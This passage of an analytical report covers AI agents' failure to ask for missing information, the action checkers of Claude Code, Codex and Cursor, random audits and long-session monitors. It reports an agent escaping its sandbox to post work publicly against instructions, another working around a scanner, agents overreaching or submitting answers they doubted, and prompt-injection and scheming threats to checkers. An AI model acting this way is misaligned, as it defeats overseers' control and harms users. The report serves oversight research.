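| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
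| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

The drop in solved tasks makes the agents look worse at asking than they are, because an agent must resolve every blocker to solve a task. If it has a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, and the chances are independent, it finds all four in only 14% of attempts. With three attempts, it succeeds at least once 36% of the time. That is close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on database tasks, down from 91%. Its recall of 61% is still poor.

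All four models solved fewer software tasks than database tasks when they had to ask for missing information. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary software practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution without noticing it. Database tasks can depend on private definitions, such as a company's definition of an "overcrowded" school, which are harder to mistake for common knowledge.

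### How the model families fail

The researchers had another model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong. The GPT models typically formed a wrong belief early and acted on it confidently. Asked to find "mentorship" badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word and searched for any badge. In another task, a database column didn't exist according to the business information, but the model built its query on it anyway. Being able to ask a person changed little, since these models seldom noticed they had anything to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task, although those tasks had four blockers on average.

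Claude more often noticed the problem but didn't act on it. It explored at length, and in some database runs without the asking tool, it wrote that the task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. When it could ask a person, it was less likely to stall before running a query, but this benefit disappeared on software tasks.

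Some of these patterns rest on few cases. The researchers used a model to sort failures into three groups. Only 20 of Claude's database runs without the tool fell into the group for pursuing the wrong goal or making things up, and in nine of those Claude submitted an answer it had reason to think was wrong. The model's sorting was consistent when repeated, which doesn't establish that people would agree with it, although the researchers did check samples by hand. They consider the patterns lasting traits of each model family, but the families failed in much more similar ways on software tasks.

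### How rewarding finished tasks teaches guessing

Elfeki and colleagues partly blame the way developers test and train agents. Most coding benchmarks supply complete instructions and score only the finished work, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks someone who knows.

Suppose an agent in training has to choose between the two Hansens. It scores one point for entering the right firm and nothing for any other outcome, so a guess scores half a point on average. If nobody in the exercise can answer questions, stopping to ask scores nothing. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than asking, so training pushes the agent towards guessing whenever it is unsure.

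The incentive changes if someone is there to answer. If asking a question deducts 0.1 points and the answer is always right, asking scores 0.9 and beats the 50–50 guess. A penalty for mistakes also helps. If a wrong entry loses a point, the guess between the Hansens scores an average of zero and the 1% guess an average of −0.98, so even stopping without an answer is better than the 1% guess.

When a task has several blockers, rewarding an agent only for the finished result can fail to teach it to ask good questions. An agent that finds each of four blockers 20% of the time will find all four about once in 600 attempts. In nearly all the other attempts, it gets no reward for the good questions it asked.

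### Training a model on its questions

The researchers tried rewarding questions directly. They trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and behavior that earns more points becomes more likely. Ask-F1 is available only at the end of a task, so they replaced it with a two-part reward. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated something already resolved. At the end of the task, it also earned points equal to the share of blockers it had found.

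A model that finds three of four blockers and asks two useless questions therefore scores 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75, or 1.45 points. A model that never asks scores zero. In a task with four blockers, finding one more adds 0.55 points, so a model still gains if it asks five useless questions to find it, which loses 0.5 points. Solving the task adds nothing to this reward.

Elfeki and colleagues trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. Precision and recall both improved, and the model solved more tasks even though the reward did not depend on solving them. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although these gains were smaller than those on the kind of task used in training.

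They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, and not just tricks for one kind of work. The transfer is good evidence for that, but a simpler explanation is possible. Both kinds of task used the same tool and the same simulated person, and every task had at least three blockers, so a model could improve on both by learning only that something is always missing. The rise in precision suggests that it learned more than this, since asking more questions without choosing them better would tend to waste more of them. There were only 30 test tasks, though, so each one accounts for more than three percentage points.

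Mixing in tasks with complete instructions would make a better test. Under the same reward, each question in such a task loses the agent 0.1 points, so the best policy is to ask nothing. *CLEAT* (2026), which describes another way to train agents to ask, includes a test of this kind. Its agent asked on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. Agents using some other methods asked about equally often on vague instructions but made worse decisions overall, which means they asked more often when nothing was missing.

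### Results since April

Developers usually run a model in a harness, a program that supplies its tools and standing instructions. The original experiments used only one harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) reported results for newer models in commercial products. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Some harnesses strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code, which is when many blockers appear.

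The researchers then added a tool for asking and rewrote the instructions. When they told Codex that it "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail, its result rose from 7% to 53%. Similar wording raised Claude Code's result only to 12%. Claude Code did better when the researchers forbade it to infer answers from the existing code, and its best result was 15%.

Codex's training was the same for the 7% and 53% results, so much of its failure must have come from a reluctance to ask, which different instructions could change. But the stronger instructions may be a poor choice for everyday work. The answer to a developer's question is often in the code, and an agent that is not allowed to look there will interrupt people for things it could have found. Most of this disruption does not show up in a benchmark where every task has blockers.

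Scale also ranks new models on a leaderboard. In June 2026, the best results on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page were still below 30%. By October, Scale Labs listed scores more than twice as high:

| Leaderboard | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.67% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.33% |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 21.00% |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.33% |
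| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 9.33% |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67% |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.89% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65.32% |

The June ranking was based on the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The measure for the October listing isn't stated, but if it is the same, the conclusion that leading agents can't tell when to ask is out of date. By the earlier calculation, an agent that solves 80% of the tasks must be finding about four in five blockers.

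There are two reasons to be careful with the October scores. First, the top two models come from Meta, whose chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, came from Scale (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored nearly as high as the second Meta model, though, so the ties between Meta and Scale probably don't explain the whole improvement. Second, two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. Scale tries to limit this by listing a model only the first time its maker encounters the questions.

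A solve rate also doesn't measure how many questions an agent needed. An agent that asks 50 questions per task can find nearly every blocker but exhaust the person answering. The October listing gives no Ask-F1 scores, so the new models may be better at judging when to ask, or they may just ask far more questions.

### Other tests of asking

In most earlier tests, the gap is in the request itself, so an agent can spot it before starting work. *ClarEval* (2026) penalised asking too much, although Elfeki and colleagues, whose paper appeared a month later, write that no earlier measure did. *ClarEval* scored coding agents on how many missing requirements they identified and how many turns of conversation they took, so redundant questions lowered the score. Most of the eleven agents tested had no systematic way of clarifying a request.

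Agents have similar trouble outside coding. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* separates ordinary tasks for an in-car assistant from ambiguous ones, in which the assistant has to work out which of several things the user means. A model gets credit only if it succeeds in all three attempts, whereas HiL-Bench requires only one success in three. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80% on the ordinary tasks and 46% on the ambiguous ones, and GPT-5 scored 66% and 36%.

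Agents should ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage, for example when changing a server the business runs on rather than a test server. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested this in OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, with 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software systems. The tasks varied in how clearly the instruction identified its target and how far the damage could spread, while the safe action stayed the same. Unclear targets accounted for most of the actions on the wrong system, and signs that a mistake could spread widely had only a weak effect on what the agents did.

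Tests also differ in how much credit they give for a question. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts any explicit request for needed information, even if the agent carries on without waiting for a reply. It scores the run as though that one question had brought everything that was missing, using the agent's average result from three runs with complete instructions. If the agent succeeds in two of those three, the run in which it asks gets 0.67. HiL-Bench gives no credit for a solution unless the agent has resolved every blocker, so the same agent could do well on one test and badly on the other.

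*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to the calculation a company would need, because its score weights mistakes by how serious they are. It compares pairs of cases that differ by a controlled change in the state of the work, of a kind that might make escalation necessary. Ask-F1 doesn't weight mistakes this way, although in healthcare a missed escalation can do far more harm than an unnecessary question.

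### Asking in everyday use

Deployed agents ask more often than one might expect from the April results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions to compare how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification with how often people interrupted it. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Interruptions also rose with complexity, but more slowly, and on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

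People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, which they rarely need to do if they approve every action.

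Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. These users may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the difference could come from the kind of person who keeps using a coding agent, since the comparison is between users with different amounts of experience. The rise doesn't establish that experienced users catch most of the agent's mistakes.

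Claude itself classified the stops and the interruptions, and Anthropic couldn't check its classifications by reading the conversations. The company warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. It also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the training rewards asking as well as finishing work.

An agent can ask often in real use and still do poorly on HiL-Bench, because Anthropic's count of questions and the benchmark measure different things. Calculating recall would also require the number of questions Claude should have asked, which nobody has for real sessions. Interruptions can't supply that number, because people interrupt only when they notice a problem. If an agent asks 100 necessary questions in a week and fails to ask another 50, it asks often but still misses a third of the cases where it should have asked.

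In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per software task, more than any other model in the paper and more than the average of 3.6 blockers in a task. Only about a quarter of its questions were relevant, and it found about a third of the blockers.

The reasons for stopping also differ. In Anthropic's sample, 35% of Claude's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 12% to ask for credentials or access, and 11% to ask for approval. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, which is the closest match to what HiL-Bench tests. An agent can easily recognise that it lacks a password because the login fails, but it gets no such error when it picks its own definition of a quick pit stop.

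People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Some of these were presumably missed escalations, where Claude could have asked for the information before going wrong. If the 32% share holds for both new and experienced users, people interrupted for this reason in roughly 2 to 3% of turns. The true number of missed escalations could be much higher, since this counts only the cases that someone noticed.

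HiL-Bench probably overstates how often agents doing ordinary work fail to ask a necessary question. Its experts removed every sensible default and gave each task several gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing. In ordinary work, a developer who asks for a button usually doesn't mind which of two similar shades of blue it is, and would find a question about it annoying.

A company can measure recall on its own work by building a small version of the benchmark. It could take 100 old invoices with known outcomes and remove or contradict a necessary fact in half of them. It could then count how often the agent fails to ask about an altered invoice and how often it asks unnecessarily about an intact one.

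## Catching errors the system does not report

A test with altered invoices shows whether an agent asks when a fact is missing, but an agent can also do harm without noticing that anything is missing. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its log of internal incidents, a user told an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent misjudged what it was allowed to do, so it saw no need to ask.

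Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may understand the goal but go further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happens to find. It may misjudge how far the damage could spread, as when it takes a shared database for a test copy. It may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection). Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. The agent usually has no reason to stop and ask in the first three cases, and in the fourth it may avoid asking because the person might refuse.

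A separate reviewer addresses this by taking the decision away from the agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI separates the two because training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, so it tends to treat an approval step as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

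### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's auto mode is probably the best-documented checker of this kind. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. An action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed allow rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. Narrow rules that the user has written also apply, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
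2. Edits to most files inside the project go ahead too, because version control keeps the old copies and a person can review the changes later.
3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that gives a yes or no answer, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model gets the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
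5. If the decision is still to block, the action doesn't run. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user about the action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes.

The user can look at a list of recent blocks at any time, but has to answer only at the last step. In March, if a session had nobody there to ask, Claude Code ended it when it reached the limit. Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

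The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve a bad action. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. As a result, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job by number, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the checker got worse at spotting overreach. With the actions alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

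The main difficulty is working out what the user has authorised. Under its instructions, the checker treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An approval has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action. The checker also enforces prohibitions, so if the user writes "don't push", it blocks attempts to upload code that it would otherwise allow. But it rereads the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, so a prohibition can disappear with the message that contained it. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule.

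Claude Code also guards against failures of the checker itself by denying the action when the checker returns no verdict. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the car kept driving as before when its operator stopped watching.

Auto mode works against escalation by encouraging Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them. The checker makes up for this when a wrong guess would be dangerous, but not when the guess looks harmless, such as the agent's own definition of a "quick" pit stop. A user who switches auto mode on may therefore get fewer questions about the gaps that HiL-Bench tests.

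### Ten dangerous actions among 10,000

Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the filter followed by reasoning. Its tests used the 10,000 ordinary actions, the 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
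| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes most of the false alarms and lets more dangerous actions through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are, which nobody knows. Suppose there are 10 among 10,000:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | about 8 | about 2 |
| Harmless actions | about 40 | about 9,950 |

The checker wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, but harmless actions so outnumber dangerous ones that just one block in six is correct. If every block went to a person, five questions in six would be false alarms, and approval fatigue would soon follow. Auto mode sends blocks back to the agent, so a false alarm usually means one more attempt.

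With the filter alone, the checker would catch about nine of the 10 dangerous actions and wrongly block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the reasoning step prevents roughly 810 of those false blocks but lets one more dangerous action through. The step is worth having unless a missed action does more than about 800 times as much damage as a false block. Deleting a production database could easily exceed that, which is a good reason to leave such actions to fixed rules or a person. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the checker should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside.

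The limit of three blocks in a row seems sensible given these rates. If false alarms occurred at random, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. Three blocks in a row nearly always mean that the agent keeps attempting much the same thing, so either the agent or the checker has misunderstood the user, and the user can say which.

With only 52 cases, the checker's miss rate for dangerous actions is uncertain, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only cases that an employee or a later review noticed, and cases that everyone overlooked may be harder for a checker to catch too.

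The miss rate may have fallen since March. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the checker in response. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But these attacks were deliberately malicious, whereas in the 52 real cases the agent was trying to help. The August announcement does not report a new test on those 52 cases.

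The number of blocks doesn't show how well a checker works, because it includes false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, harmless actions alone would produce a block in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 actions. Gusto's checker may well have stopped some dangerous commands, but the 10% figure doesn't show whether it did.

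### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from accounts whose holders had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. An easily reversed change in the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and permanent damage to a whole company scores 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

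The two percentages include only harm of level 7 or above. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on the choice of level 7 as the cutoff.

The comparison is still not a controlled trial, since users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also have flagged sessions as their base, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode or the share that its systems flagged. The following invented figures reproduce its percentages even though serious harm is equally common in both modes:

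| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 200 | 525 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | about 13 | about 13 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.13% | 0.13% |

This could happen if auto-mode sessions run longer and collect more minor flags. The comparison might equally understate the benefit if people use auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks, because each session then offers more opportunities for harm. A trial would assign the mode at random and then grade a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not. People would also need to grade some of the sampled sessions, since a model grader may overlook the same kinds of harm as the checker.

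The comparison makes it harder to believe that manual approval in ordinary use is much safer than auto mode. For that to be true, the selection effects would have to hide a large difference in the opposite direction.

### Checkers from OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor each have a checker called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands without asking for permission. Any action outside the sandbox needs approval, which Auto-review gives in place of the user.

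Trębacz and colleagues illustrate automated review with 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have required 720 interruptions.

The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, which Trębacz and colleagues checked against requests that users had approved. Some refusals among the other 0.9% may have been correct, even though they appear to be mistakes by this measure, because users approve many requests without much thought. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user who disagrees with a refusal can use an override to allow one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks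 it again and can still refuse.

Trębacz and colleagues say their checker does not protect against a scheming model, one that deliberately hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. They recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside the checker, including monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

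Cursor's checker can open files in the user's workspace before it decides. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, point out that a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. Reading the script settles this, but the checker may then read text written by an attacker, which Anthropic's design tries to avoid. Gomes and McPeak tested their checker on 6,122 labeled actions from real sessions and on artificial dangerous cases. They also ran cases repeatedly, and if the checker allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that its instructions were too vague.

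| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker reviews | Actions outside the allow rules, except most edits to project files | Requests to leave the sandbox | Actions that allow lists and the sandbox don't cover |
| Published rate of blocking | 0.4% of ordinary actions, wrongly | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Published rate of misses | 17% of 52 real overreaching actions | 9.7% of artificial overreaching actions | None |

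The table is not enough to rank the three systems. Codex's 9.7% comes from artificial cases, and Claude Code's checker did better on artificial cases than on real ones. Cursor's 4% could include every dangerous action or hardly any of them. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode lead to an interruption, which helps with staffing but is weak evidence about safety.

One test ran the same attacks against two of the products. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models without the checker, so the test shows little about how well Anthropic's checker works. It gives better evidence about OpenAI's reviewer. Without the reviewer, 19.03% of attacks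 succeeded, so it stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked.

These products check whether an action is permitted and safe, but they are much less suited to checking whether it is correct. When the accounts agent wrongly matches the Odense invoice to the Aarhus firm, the user has asked it to process invoices, the supplier is on the list and the amount is ordinary. A checker that looks at the request and the proposed action has no basis for flagging the error.

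### Random audits of unflagged work

Companies can look for errors the system does not report by having a person check a random sample of unflagged cases against outside evidence. Because the sample is random, it can include errors the system made with high confidence.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that a sample of n cases contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 cases and an error rate of 1%, this is

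0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/n. A single error among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

A clean audit of 300 cases is reassuring about common errors. If a company handles 10,000 invoices a month, though, an error rate just below 1% still means nearly 100 wrong ones. Ruling out lower rates takes many more cases:

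| Error rate to rule out | Cases to check without finding an error | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

This matters most when the rare errors are also the most serious. Suppose one payment in 10,000 sends $1 million to the wrong account, and one in 200 contains a $50 mistake. With 10,000 payments a month, the large errors cost an average of $1 million a month and the small ones cost $2,500. An audit of 300 payments has a 78% chance of finding at least one small mistake but only a 3% chance of finding a large one. The company would probably fix the $50 mistakes and conclude that its audits were working.

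When dangerous cases are rare, a random sample may contain too few to measure the detection rate reliably. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 20 defects among 1,000 items. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of them, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling the rare cases more heavily, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, reduces this problem.

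Suppose 200 of the 10,000 payments are large. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them. The company could instead check 100 large payments and 200 small ones. Suppose it finds four errors among the large payments and one among the small. Because it checked half of the large payments and one in 49 of the small ones, each error in a large payment counts as two and the error in a small payment counts as 49. The estimate is 8 + 49 = 57 errors, or 0.57% of all payments, although the error rate in the sample is 1.7%. With another 100 checks, the company could review every large payment and would not need to estimate the errors among them.

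This works only if the company can tell beforehand which cases could cause serious damage. The amount of a payment is easy to see, but it is harder to know which change to a program might expose customer data a year later.

An audit also depends on the auditor recognising errors, and people are bad at spotting rare ones. If the auditor recognises only 60% of wrong invoices, finding no errors in 300 cases rules out an error rate above 1.7%, not 1%. The company can estimate the share of errors the auditor catches by adding known errors to the sample. It should also give the auditor evidence that the agent didn't have, because someone who checks the Odense invoice against the same incomplete records will approve it too.

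The formula holds only if the sampled cases are independent. Zero successes in the 720 attacks on Claude would suggest a success rate below 0.4%, but the attacks covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the upper limit is closer to 4%. Invoices from the same supplier are not independent either, since one wrong record can cause errors in all of them. The result describes the agent as it was during the audit, so a new model or a newly acquired subsidiary calls for a new sample.

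An audit finds an error after it has happened. That is fine for an invoice the company can correct with a phone call. For an irreversible action, the audit can only help prevent the next error, so it can't replace a check before the action.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

Checking actions one at a time also works less well as agents run for longer. In the example with 10 dangerous actions, the checker missed about two in 10,000 actions. If those misses occur at random, a session of 1,000 actions has an 18% chance of at least one miss, and a session of 10,000 has an 86% chance. A harmful series of actions may also contain no single step that a checker would block.

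OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods, which the company had made available to some employees. In one evaluation, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet, then posted its work publicly.

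Two instructions conflicted, and the model could have settled which applied with a one-line question. The sandbox was a second reason to stop and ask. Earlier models had hit the same barrier and given up on the public submission, so OpenAI had in effect been relying on their lack of persistence.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by a Claude model. The harm in this case was slight, and the contest arguably benefited. Exposing confidential material in the same way would have been serious, because nobody can take back information once others have copied it.

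In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, it tried another way. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was working around the scanner, but the control in place examined only one action at a time. OpenAI concluded that a safety system has to consider what a series of actions would achieve together.

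OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews each session while it is running. When the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the record and decides whether to continue. This is still escalation, but the monitor can trigger it without a request from the model. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it had found that models tended to lose track of them in long sessions.

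OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It gives no numbers, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behavior in the replays. One of the missed actions was a command that would have tried to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its server. The command timed out before it ran, so rating this miss as low severity seems to credit the safeguards for a lucky outcome.

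OpenAI restored limited access after these changes and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions. A monitor that pauses long sessions too readily would bring back the problem that made people switch off approval prompts.

Auto mode also considers sequences of actions to some extent. Its checker receives the earlier actions in a session, treats a chain of commands as one action, and counts the actions it blocks. When Claude delegates part of a task to another agent, the checker reviews that agent's whole record before Claude uses the agent's report. These checks still mostly decide whether to allow the next step, and the count goes up only when the checker blocks something, so a series of allowed steps does not raise it.

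### Human oversight under Article 14

Regulators have also had to decide how much a person should be able to see and stop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Its demands vary with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting, and they concern what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

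| The person must be able to | Escalation alone provides |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor its operation, including for anomalies | A view of the cases that the trigger flags |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Nothing directly |
| Interpret its output correctly | At best, an explanation of the cases it escalates |
| Decide in any situation to ignore, override or reverse its output | A decision on the cases it escalates |
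| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A pause when the system asks for one |

Escalation alone probably doesn't meet these requirements. The first includes detecting unexpected performance, and a person who sees only the cases the system escalates can't detect an error it doesn't report. The right to override applies "in any particular situation", which must include cases the system didn't escalate. A stop button also has to work when the system hasn't escalated anything.

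But Article 14 asks for appropriate and proportionate measures, and doesn't say that someone must watch the system all the time or approve each action. A system that escalates doubtful cases could plausibly comply if it also kept records that people could inspect, alerted them to unusual behavior, let them reverse decisions and had a working stop button. Random audits would help show that someone was actually looking for anomalies. It is unclear how much of this is enough. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that further guidelines on compliance would follow.

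The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. According to the law firm Steptoe, Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers through existing EU safety law. An agent that processes supplier invoices probably falls outside both groups, although its owner may want similar safeguards anyway.

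A company can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by putting a person in the loop. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

The law comes close to requiring action-by-action approval for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The user of such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, even when the system's confidence is high. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

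## Putting one question to a person

People can confirm an identification or settle a payment only if they understand the question. A system that stops at the right moment can still get a wrong answer if it asks a bad question. The person answering has usually been busy with something else and knows less about the case than the system does.

### What to put in the question

The agent could forward the Hansen invoice with the message "Vendor unclear, please review", but that would leave the whole problem to the clerk, who would have to open the records, find out that there are two Hansens, work out why the agent stopped and guess what information it needs.

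Before asking a person, the agent can list the actions it might take next, drop those its instructions rule out, and look up whatever it can find without help. It then asks for the fact or choice that decides between the remaining actions. Here, those are entering the invoice under the Odense firm or the Aarhus one.

Jarmak, who runs a fleet of coding agents, requires every escalation to name the outcome at stake, ask something answerable in one line, list the options, recommend one and explain why the system can't decide. She hasn't measured whether this saves time or prevents errors. Her list also leaves out the evidence against the recommendation, what each choice would cause and the deadline. With those added, and the recommendation left out for now, the question might look like this:

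| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which firm sent this $3,200 invoice? |
| Options | Hansen in Odense; Hansen in Aarhus; neither of these; can't tell |
| Evidence for Odense | It has an open order for exactly $3,200 |
| Evidence for Aarhus | It usually bills in the first week of the month, and Odense usually doesn't |
| What each choice causes | The agent prepares a payment to the firm you pick. If you pick neither, it asks the sender for a registration number. If you can't tell, it asks the employee who placed the order |
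| Why the agent can't decide | The invoice has no address or registration number |
| Deadline | Friday noon. After that, the invoice waits for next week's payments |

The form needs a "Neither of these" button because the agent's list may be wrong. If the right firm is missing from the list in five cases out of 100, a form with only two buttons produces five wrong answers, however careful the clerk is. The robot system KnowNo added a similar option for the same reason. The form also needs a "Can't tell" button. Without one, a clerk who doesn't know has to guess, and the agent will treat the guess as a reliable answer.

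If the agent stopped because two of its instructions conflict, the question should go to someone with authority over them, not to a clerk.

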